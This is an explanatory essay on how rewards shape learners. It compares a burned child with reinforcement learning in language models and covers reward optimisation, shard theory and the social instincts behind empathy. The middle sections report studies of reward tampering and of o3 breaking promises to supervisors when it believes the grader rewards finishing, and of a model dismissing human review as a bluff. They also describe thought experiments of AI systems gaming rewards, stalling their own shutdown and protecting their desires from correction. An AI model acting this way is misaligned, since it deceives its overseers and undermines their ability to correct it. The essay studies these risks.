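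A reward that only adjusts a model's weights gives the model nothing to reason about. A burned child feels pain, which changes the child's habits but is also something the child can reason about. The child can cry about it, point to where it hurts, remember it the next day and ask whether the oven hurts too.

Pain also gives more information about what went wrong. It starts while the hand is still at the stove, and the child feels it in the finger that touched the stove. GRPO as DeepSeek used it applies one number to a whole answer. If a model reasons well for 200 lines and then makes a mistake in the last one, the algorithm makes the good lines less likely too. This mostly averages out over millions of attempts, since good lines turn up more often in right answers, but a child has to learn which movement was the mistake from far fewer burns.

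The dull pain after a burn lasts for hours or days, and knocking the finger renews it. R1-Zero's training program, by contrast, used each attempt for one pass of updates and then moved on to new attempts.

The biggest difference may be that people keep learning from pain throughout their lives. The brain has its own source of reward and punishment, which *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, calls the steering subsystem and distinguishes from the subsystem that learns. An adult who moves to a house with an unfamiliar cooker can still learn from a burn. Children who feel no pain lack this signal, so their families have to check them for new injuries every day. A language model's reward function is part of its developer's training system. After the model is released, its advice can hurt a user without changing the model's weights, unless the developer collects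 the case for a later round of training.

The two signals are still related. Subtracting the group's mean from a reward resembles subtracting expected pain from actual pain, so both kinds of learner respond to surprise. Whether a language model has any states that resemble pain is a separate question, because the update rule works the same way in either case.

### What a language model knows before its first penalty

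The two-action machine touched the stove half the time at first because it had no information about stoves. A pretrained language model has already learned from text that stoves burn, so if a developer asks it to plan a robot's movements in a kitchen, it is unlikely to put the arm on the hotplate.

As a result, the penalty has little effect. Suppose the pretrained model touches the hotplate in one plan out of a thousand. In a group of 16 plans, the chance that at least one includes a touch is about 1.6%. In the other 98.4% of groups, the stove makes no difference to the plans' scores, so training teaches the model nothing about it. When a plan does include a touch, the penalty makes such plans rarer, but it doesn't have to teach the model that stoves are hot. A child's burn may both teach the child that stoves are hot and make the child less likely to touch one again.

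A model can also learn within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. If a user mentions that the left burner stays hot for an hour after use, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation. The next conversation starts without the information unless a program has saved it. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) directly compares learning with and without weight changes. One system practises tasks and builds up a bank of skills that it can use with its weights unchanged. Of the methods the paper evaluates, only GRPO, included for comparison, changes the weights.

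A system can learn from reward without changing its weights if it receives the reward as an input. Suppose a simple network has learned to pull the left of two levers because only that one gives a reward. If someone switches the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. A network that also receives a record of its recent rewards, and that was trained through many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures with its weights frozen, which is closer to how a child learns in a new kitchen.

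In the interview with Patel, Sutton objected that language models do not learn from experience. He has since founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that do. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they propose a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is entirely curable.

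Patel defended pretraining as a base for such learning in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He called imitation a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. He expects language models to reach human-level generality first, but expects the systems those models then build to follow Sutton's vision.

Sutton's objection applies well to pretraining and to a released model whose weights no longer change, but less well to the reinforcement learning in between. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts of its own, which a program checked against known answers. But this learning stops when the training stage ends, whereas a child who burns a finger on an induction hob that isn't glowing will remember it without anyone organising a new round of training.

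### Does a trained system come to want reward?

Just as a burned child might come to dislike stoves or only pain, a system rewarded for a task might come to want the task done or to want the reward. Alignment researchers have been divided for years over which happens.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training an agent with rewards does not, by default, make it want reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The press strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, which were probably about rubbish, bins and how to move the arm. The robot may later work out that pressing the button changes it. But no thought about the button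 has ever led to a press, so training has given the robot no reason to press it.

In the stove calculation, similarly, the penalty moved one score down and another up, and nothing in the result represents the penalty itself.

Turner argues that when training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. So training need not produce systems that want reward, though many people expect it to. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people want other things.

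Another reply cites theorems that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume an agent that tries everything. A person may be certain that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still never take it, so the brain's learning rule never reinforces taking it. An agent that already cares about putting rubbish away also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change the agent into one that cares about buttons.

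In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world. Many critics think this leaves out the systems that matter most. A planning agent predicts the results of several actions, estimates how good each result is, and picks the action with the best estimate. If it learned those estimates by predicting reward, it does choose actions for the reward it expects from them. A Go program that searches for the positions with the best chance of winning works roughly this way.

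*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses a hypothetical chatbot to show where this could lead. One part of the chatbot, the critic, learns to predict the rewards that human raters will give, and the chatbot outputs only text that the critic rates highly. At first the critic might learn to favour honesty, because raters mark down statements they can tell are false. But raters also sometimes reward falsehoods they believe and penalise truths they don't. A critic that favours whatever the rater already believes will therefore predict rewards better than one that favours honesty, and it is about as simple to learn. As the critic's predictions improve, the chatbot gets closer to pursuing reward itself. The essay notes that current language models have no such separate critic and start out from human patterns of reasoning, which probably helps to explain why they are mostly nice.

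Critics also say that the restriction to policy-gradient methods gives less protection than it seems to. An ordinary policy-gradient method could produce the network that switches levers after a few failures. The method itself does no planning, but the network it produces tracks reward and acts to get more of it.

Human behavior doesn't fully support either side. People plan, and their brains learn from reward, yet many say they would refuse a machine offering a lifetime of perfect experiences, and some die to protect others. But many people pursue pleasure for its own sake, and Turner accepts in the essay that some care about reward directly.

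Turner later reviewed the essay and still holds that reward is not by definition the system's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not express goals, and that training will probably not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. But he withdrew a supporting argument from 2022, that training cannot reinforce thoughts about reward because a system early in training has no concept of it. A language model learns the concept from text before it receives its first reward. That text also includes many stories in which clever machines will do anything for reward, and the model may come to imitate them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

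Turner also complains that people use "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into code so that the tests pass, and reward tampering, such as overwriting the program that computes the score. Recent models often game specifications, but Turner considers this weak evidence of whether they want reward.

### Tests of tampering and reward-seeking

The best-known test of tampering is "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic tried to lead the company's model Claude, by gradual steps, to change its own reward function. Claude did so in very few of about 33,000 trials (8, by Turner's count), which Turner takes as support for his view. But the models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and a low rate of tampering doesn't rule out that a model is pursuing reward, since it can pursue a high score without changing the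 mechanism that assigns it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test for that interest. A model that wants to please its grader, the program that scores its work, behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and developers agree. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts implying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Putting the claims in training documents rather than the prompt made the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognise a test.

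Each copy then faced a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and ran about 300 trials per condition.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
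|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could achieve its goal only by falsifying regulatory reports, and in tests of trivial choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. In the trivial tests, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader over users, leadership or a made-up European law, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. This increase was clear in some coding tasks and doubtful in others.

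To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of task. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

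These results count against any claim that reward training leaves models indifferent to what gets rewarded. They don't refute Turner's prediction, which is about systems that try to influence the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model seeks reward if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They also tested an unfinished version of an older model.

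Still, there are signs of something similar in newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal patterns that distinguished tasks with easily exploited scoring from others, and the distinction became sharper during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So a model can learn to anticipate its reward even though it doesn't observe it.

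Finding out why such a model seeks reward is harder. It might seek reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another possibility, a model that seeks to be selected for use by developers and would give up reward if that helped it get selected. The two might behave the same way during training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows how hard they are to tell apart. In the experiment, versions of o3 had to give a number, and a stray field in the prompt hinted that a number that violated the instructions would earn reward. The version from late in training followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost". It sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that doing so would be misaligned or that a human would review its reasoning.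 It sometimes dismissed the warning about human review as a bluff.

In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that a model with hidden long-term aims would never take such obvious bait, because doing so would expose it, so this model was probably just pursuing the reward. The reply was that a model with hidden aims could correctly judge that nobody would order an expensive retraining over a toy exercise, and that it would then lose nothing by taking the bait.

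## Whether the burn teaches a value or only a fact

A child who has learned to keep away from the stove may not have gained a new value. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The child already disliked pain before touching the stove.
2. The burn taught the child that touching the stove causes pain.
3. The child now avoids the stove in order to avoid pain, so the avoidance has instrumental value.
4. The child's terminal values haven't changed, because the child dislikes pain exactly as before.

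In a machine, the reward function takes the place of a child's dislike of pain. If this reasoning is sound, penalties can teach a machine which actions lead to bad outcomes, but experience alone would never give it new values, because someone must first decide which outcomes are bad and write that into the reward function.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how reward works in the brain, gives a similar example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Someone sees Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that it leads to ice cream. This gives them a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. Most people also have a built-in wish to fit in, so seeing Ahmed there can make the queue itself a little attractive. A machine without that wish would learn only where to get ice cream.

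### What the burn changes

The dislike of pain almost certainly comes before the burn. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces such dislikes to natural selection. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids fatal poisoning, so the bitter taste serves as a proxy for danger, as pain does for bodily harm. The dislike of pain therefore began as a means to survival, but the child treats avoiding pain as an end and will cry at a vaccination that prevents a disease.

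The burn may teach more than a fact. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that go on constantly in the brain. One updates a person's picture of the world without changing what they want, as when they hear that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

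A burn teaches a child that stoves hurt and also makes the child dislike the sight of one. Such a dislike can persist without a belief to support it. Martin Seligman came to dislike béarnaise sauce after an illness, even though he knew that flu, not the sauce, had made him ill. If he had learned only a fact, correcting it would have ended the dislike. The burned child also has a new dislike, and it is an open question whether that dislike could ever become independent of the pain that produced it.

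The claim that someone has to write the machine's values also needs qualifying. Byrnes points out that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, so a model trained on the writing of mostly decent people will tend to produce decent answers, although nobody wrote a reward function for decency. Heylighen calls the results "acquired preferences" and contrasts them with the inherent values of living things, which have to keep themselves alive. The two have different origins, but an acquired preference may guide behaviour just as firmly as an inherent value. So the argument from the stove applies best to a machine that learns mainly from reward and starts with little or no human text.

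### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that experience creates new values. Their shard theory starts with simple rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many smiles, the person has a lasting tendency, called a shard, that becomes active in situations involving friends and favours decisions that are good for the friendship.

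On this theory, a person's values are a collection of such shards. A potter might start working for a teacher's praise and end up caring about the glaze on the underside of a bowl, where nobody will look. A love of honesty could develop in the same way.

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes could not have directly supplied values such as caring about family. Concepts such as "family" and "death" form in the cortex during a person's life, and the cortex probably starts out random, so a concept has no predictable location. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about family and rewards them. They can build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells of the eye are in predictable places. AI developers face the same obstacle. Before they train a network, they don't know where its concept of a tree will be, so they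 can't write a reward function that counts the trees the network represents. Since most people do care about their families, Turner infers that simple built-in rewards and ordinary learning must together produce this care.

Concepts may end up in roughly the same places in most brains. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever caring depended on that circuit. But genes might not need to specify the place. They could encode a few crude templates of a face and attach the reward to whichever cells in the finished brain respond most strongly to those templates.

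One reader objected that evolution had built a working control system long before the cortex and then tied the cortex to it. Just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old bodily fear responses, which suggests that the older system has some access to learned ideas. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the access extends to abstract concepts. Turner put the chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought at 3%, which seems too confident given how little anyone has tested this.

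A comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, roughly estimates that describing the brain's built-in reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Most desires must therefore be learned. But those desires could still be instrumental rather than held for their own sake, because a short reward function in a complicated world can also produce a huge number of instrumental desires. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but players have learned to want open files, safe kings and thousands of other things that help them win.

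### People who refuse a drug

A learned value can oppose a built-in signal, as it does when people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes notes that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would rate taking it as good, but they abstain because their value function rates it as bad. Some people also change the signal itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

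The alcoholic is a better example than someone who has never tried a drug, because that person has no experience of its reward. The alcoholic has felt the reward of drinking thousands of times and still wants to be sober, at least in the morning when it is time to take the pill.

These cases refute the idea that people always do what their reward function rates most highly, but they don't show that learned values don't need reward at all. The alcoholic may want to be sober to keep a marriage or avoid liver disease, and those wishes could depend on other built-in rewards, such as affection and freedom from pain.

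Byrnes asks the reader to imagine having programmed the reward function of someone who resists a drug. People usually admire such resistance, but the programmer would see a system that avoids what it was supposed to like and then rewrites the function to suit itself. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls a milder version "deliberate incomplete exploration" and gives the example of never smoking for fear of coming to like it. An AI system could use this strategy to protect good values or to avoid any experience that might correct bad ones.

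### Whether learned values last

Byrnes accepts that people acquire desires through experience but thinks most of them fade unless they keep predicting reward. *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* contrasts two accounts of growing up. In one, children learn certain habits of thought and keep them for life. In the other, which Byrnes thinks is usually right, learning never stops, and people gradually settle into whatever their built-in reward function favours in their current surroundings.

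A desire can persist without being rewarded every time. If visiting a friend gives a reward of 1 on half of visits and 0 on the rest, the expected reward settles at around 0.5. But if the friend turns cold and every visit gives 0, the expected reward falls towards 0 through extinction, and the wish to visit should fade with it.

Byrnes's main evidence is that parenting style has some effect on how children behave, but the effect fades once they grow up, at least outside cases of abuse and neglect. Adult personality depends more on genes, which Byrnes thinks work partly by giving people different reward functions. Adults also change with their culture, as Americans did in their views on gay marriage. That example is weaker than Byrnes suggests, because a minority still opposes gay marriage and part of the shift came from younger people replacing older ones, not from people changing their minds.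 Personality studies may also miss more specific values, since two sisters can be equally conscientious while one devotes her life to pottery and the other to prison reform.

Byrnes admits exceptions, such as childhood phobias and regional accents. People can also keep a desire alive by choosing their experiences. The potter joins a guild, marries another potter and is soon surrounded by people who notice glazes. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes someone several years into a disarmament project who turns down a meditation workshop because it would make them content with the world as it is, which would end the project. Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to protect their desires for the same reason, but doesn't think this is inevitable. Many people, however, are glad that their desires have changed with age.

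This leaves developers with two bad options, and Byrnes has no solution. If a system's desires keep adjusting to the reward function, they will eventually fit that function's mistakes too. If the adjusting stops early, the desires will depend on what the system happened to learn first. They may also be based on a vague concept such as "human flourishing", which the system could extend to new situations in ways that people would find absurd.

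A reader replied that Byrnes gives too much weight to instinct and too little to culture. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and accepted it. Their social instincts were presumably much like ours, so the later revulsion at slavery must come in large part from ideas that people first learned and then came to feel. If that is right, learning can change values as well as facts, and a system trained on human writing might pick up some of the same values.

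### Means that become ends

The potter first cared about hidden glazes as a means to something else and now cares about them for their own sake, which does no harm. But a reward function that treats a means as an end can ruin a machine's behaviour. Marklund and colleagues built a three-state model that shows how small an error can do this.

Suppose the goal state has a reward of 20, the intermediate state −1 and the common state 0. An agent trying to leave the common state has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step, so a full loop takes 102 steps on average and yields 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

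The value of a state is how much more an agent can expect to earn by starting there than by starting in the common state. From the intermediate state, the agent earns −1 and then 20 in two steps. At its average rate it would earn about 0.37 in that time, so the state's value is 19 − 0.37 ≈ 18.6. The goal state's value is 20 − 0.19 ≈ 19.8. The two states are almost equally valuable, even though the agent loses a point on entering the intermediate state and earns 20 on entering the goal state.

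Now suppose the developers' reward function is a mixture of the true reward and this value.

| What the agent receives | Intermediate state | Goal state | Average per step if it loops | Average per step if it stays in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 95% reward, 5% value | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
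| Value only | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

The best policy is still to loop when value makes up 5% of the mixture, but at 10% it is to stop just before the goal and stay there forever, which earns −1 per step in true reward. The switch comes at about 6%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent will get stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

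Developers can end up with the bottom row by accident, because people's choices depend on value as well as reward. If raters compare clips that show single steps of behaviour, the usual method mistakenly converges on the value function itself as it gets more comparisons.

Something like this has happened in video games. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, and the game ends once it completes the level. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination, so it rode in circles around the destination.

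In each of these failures, the agent can rarely reach the goal but can repeat a useful step towards it without limit. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. A therapist that earns reward for each short success could keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient leaves and the rewards stop. Similarly, an AI system that earns reward for steps towards its own shutdown has a reason never to finish shutting down.

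The therapist and the shutdown case are thought experiments, and the proof covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that a real learned reward function would be an exact mixture of reward and value, but the ladder shows that the problem doesn't depend on an exact mixture.

Designers who write their own reward functions have a partial remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. They can reward an agent for progress and subtract the same amount when it loses that progress, so that going round in circles gains it nothing. This works because the designers know which rewards are for progress. When a reward function is learned from people's choices, nobody has labelled which rewards are for the goal itself and which are for steps towards it.

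### Rewards built from measurements

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes relying less on human judgement. It argues that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, profits, energy use and signs of pleasure or pain. A neural network would select and combine them to suit each user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use their feedback to adjust the combination.

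Suppose the network starts by awarding one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep. A day of 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep earns 25 points, and a day of 10,000 steps and 8 hours earns 18, so the agent urges the user to walk more. The user complains of exhaustion. If the network then raises the reward for sleep to four points an hour, the first day earns 40 and the second 42, and the agent changes its advice.

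In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He said a system that responded to human distress would change its goal as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes objects that the proposal moves the problem of choosing what to reward without solving it. The agent could strap the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker registered 100,000 steps, the agent would earn 100 points, far more than on any real day. The network could respond by ignoring steps, but then the agent could drug the user to increase sleep. If satisfaction counts, a powerful enough agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes compares the range of possible combinations to a "100-dimensional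 snake pit", where choosing cleverly doesn't help because every choice is dangerous.

The user could notice the paint shaker and complain, and Byrnes agrees that such corrections work well today. The objection concerns future agents that plan well enough to anticipate the complaint and prevent it. It also depends on Byrnes's reading of a brief sketch, and Byrnes admits that reading may be wrong.

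Measured rewards work best when they are hard to earn without achieving the goal. Silver and Sutton's model for the new era is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics by submitting proofs to a checking program. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes AlphaProof's developers as teaching it to want the rewards of doing maths. Turner would dispute the word "want". Either way, a correct checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas no comparable program can check whether someone is living well.

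### Reward as evidence

So far, reward has both changed the learner and defined the learner's goal. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that in people and animals, different things play these two roles. If the goal were the built-in signal itself, science and love would be mere routes to food, sex and safety, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. If the goal were whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, it would be unclear how anyone learned to want it, since learning already needs a goal.

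De Font-Reaulx suggests that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. Similarly, a person uses the light reaching their eye to judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the light. Someone who knows that a drug produces pleasure artificially can discount the pleasure, just as someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can discount what it seems to show.

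On this view, a burn is evidence that touching the stove is bad. An adult whose hand is numb after surgery still keeps it off the hotplate, because feeling no pain is no evidence that the hotplate is safe. Evidence other than pain can also show that something is bad. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. This account also fits the British girl who felt no pain but stopped biting her fingers after adults reasoned with her.

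De Font-Reaulx holds that nothing has purely terminal or purely instrumental value, because every desire is part of one running estimate of what is good. On this view, both the burn and a warning change that estimate, which helps explain how a fact can change what someone wants. Someone who thinks the burn teaches only a fact could reply that basic value is now the terminal value, and that the burn hasn't changed it.

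Learning from evidence works only if the signal is right on average. If pain is sometimes too strong for the harm and sometimes too weak, the errors cancel over many experiences, but more experience doesn't help if the signal is always wrong in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx describes a learner that really aims to eat healthily but has only sugar as a signal, so it never arrives at the right estimate.

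De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational AI agent of this kind would not tamper with its own reward, because tampering would only produce misleading evidence. A fitness agent that treated the step count as evidence of its user's health would have no reason to use the paint shaker. Its developers would still have to specify what they mean by health and that steps are evidence of it.

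## Why another person's pain can teach a child

A hot stove hurts the child who touches it, but when a child grabs a toy truck from a friend, it is the friend who cries. The rule that links a stove with a burn does little to discourage grabbing, because λ, the pain that follows the action, is 0 for the child who grabs, and the truck is fun. A child who learned only from their own pain and pleasure would grab more trucks, at least when no adult was around to punish it. Yet most children come to dislike making a friend cry, so something must turn the friend's distress into a signal that the child's learning rule can use.

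### From a friend's face to the child's reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a mechanism that builds on a division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds innate drives such as the dislike of pain.

The steering part can react to simple things like heat on the skin or the outline of a face. It can't interpret a thought such as "Maya is sad because I took her truck", which the cortex builds from concepts the child has learned. Turner used the same obstacle to argue that genes could not directly make people care about their families. Byrnes thinks the brain gets around it in four steps:

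1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I'm thinking about another person".
2. Small predictors in the learning part learn which thoughts go with which innate reactions. From the child's own bad moments, one of them learns to link the idea of being upset with real displeasure.
3. When the signal for another person comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to the child's own body. If the idea of being upset is active at that instant, it is probably there because Maya looks upset.
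4. The predictor responds as it would if the child were upset. The steering part combines this with the signal for another person and produces displeasure.

All this takes a fraction of a second. The child doesn't have to imagine being Maya, and the steering part receives information only about how Maya seems to feel, not what she sees or thinks.

In Byrnes's account, the strength of the reaction also depends on whether the child regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on how important that person seems. As a rough formula,

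signal = liking × importance × how the other person seems to feel

Suppose liking runs from −1 to 1, importance runs from 0 to 1, and Maya's crying counts as −10. If she is a close friend, with a liking of 1 and an importance of 0.8, the signal is 1 × 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If she is a child on the far side of the playground, with the same liking but an importance of 0.1, the signal is −1. If she is a hated rival, with a liking of −1 and an importance of 0.8, the signal is +8, so the child enjoys her crying.

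### Sympathy and approval

*Social drives 1* divides the output of this circuit into several kinds of reward, two of which matter most for moral learning. Sympathy reward is the pleasure people feel when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. Approval reward depends on how that person seems to feel about them, so admiration is pleasant and blame is unpleasant.

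Byrnes thinks one circuit can produce both compassion and a desire to be liked because of moments like eye contact. When Maya glares at the child who took her truck, her face strongly activates the child's circuit while she is thinking about the child. The feelings the circuit picks up are therefore often about the child. Someone whose circuit responds mainly in such moments will come to care a lot about being liked, while someone whose circuit also responds to people who haven't noticed them will become more compassionate.

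Approval reward can teach rules that have nothing to do with suffering. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy the habits of 17-year-olds, whom they find impressive, and ignore those of 40-year-olds. The same drive could lead a child to value honesty, ruthlessness or a style of clothing, depending on whom the child admires.

The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy alone gives a person some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Approval reward discourages this, since the friend would be furious, and Byrnes thinks it is usually the stronger of the two.

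Sympathy is easier to escape than a burn. The only way to stop a stove from burning a finger is to move the finger. But a child who can't bear Maya's crying can give the truck back or go and play in another room. Both bring relief, so the child can learn either to help or to look away. Adults can escape more subtly, by deciding that the person who is suffering is an enemy, doesn't matter, or is really doing fine. Byrnes thinks people don't always look away partly because of approval reward, since others admire compassion.

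### Distress that is out of sight

A child who cares about Maya should also mind when she cries at home. Byrnes uses a spider as an example to explain how this could work.

A person sees a large spider on the bedroom wall, and an innate detector in the brainstem produces displeasure. The spider then crawls behind the wardrobe, where it is just as dangerous but no longer triggers the detector. Thinking about a hidden spider resembles seeing one, so some of the dislike carries over at first. But if the reward function doesn't respond to hidden spiders, every moment with the spider out of view counts as harmless. The dislike fades through extinction, and the person goes to sleep next to the wardrobe. They may also learn to close their eyes when they see a spider, because that stops the displeasure too.

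Byrnes argues that, to prevent this, the brain must generalise both before and after it produces the reward signal. A predictor that has learned from visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and that response can trigger displeasure in the steering part. λ is then above 0 even though no spider is visible, so the dislike lasts.

Byrnes suggests that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what is in front of them, so remembering or imagining a spider uses the predictor without retraining it. This could explain why the predictor does not fade in the same way.

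A child with this arrangement can feel bad about Maya hours later, just by thinking about her. Without it, the child would gradually learn that crying in another house doesn't matter.

### How much of this is known

Byrnes is confident about the division into innate detectors and predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He is much less sure about the circuit for sympathy and approval, which he calls "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

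An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work also describes the theory as supported by neuroscience but far from validated in its details. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely its own notes match the memory. None of these findings shows a human circuit that responds when a friend cries.

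Rats help one another. In one experiment they freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly with. In another they chose the arm of a maze that benefited a partner. Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism, such as an innate liking for the squeak of a happy rat, could explain this.

Others doubt that sympathy needs a special circuit. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that an efficient model of the world will represent an action or feeling in much the same way no matter whose it is. A brain that has learned that being hurt is bad will then also respond negatively to the thought of someone else being hurt, unless it has learned completely separate concepts for other people.

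Byrnes's reply follows from the spider example. The overlap might produce some sympathy at first, but another person's pain doesn't predict pain for the learner, so the learner would soon stop confusing the two. A comment on *I expected quite different argument for empathy* gives an everyday example of someone distinguishing another person's feelings from their own. A player who turns a losing strategy game around at the last minute can picture the opponent's dismay perfectly well, but chuckles instead of sharing it.

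The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Empathy is not in our genes* that babies learn to catch other people's feelings by ordinary association. A crying baby hears its own crying while feeling distressed, and adults often mirror the baby's expression, so the sound and sight of distress become linked with the feeling. If Heyes is right, a child needs less built-in social machinery than Byrnes thinks, but must still feel distress themselves for the association to begin.

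### People who respond less to distress

James Blair, a neuroscientist who studies antisocial behaviour, also thinks that children learn not to hurt others from the distress they cause. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* outlines his violence inhibition model, in which a victim's sad or frightened face holds the attacker back. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* explains that Blair also treats the victim's distress as unpleasant in itself for the child who causes it, like a burn. The child learns to associate hitting with that distress and comes to feel that hitting is bad. If other people's distress has little effect on a child, the child still sees hitting as an easy way to get a toy.

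Psychopathy looks like a natural test of this theory. It combines superficial charm, lack of empathy and impulsive behaviour. In children, psychologists speak of callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of empathy and guilt.

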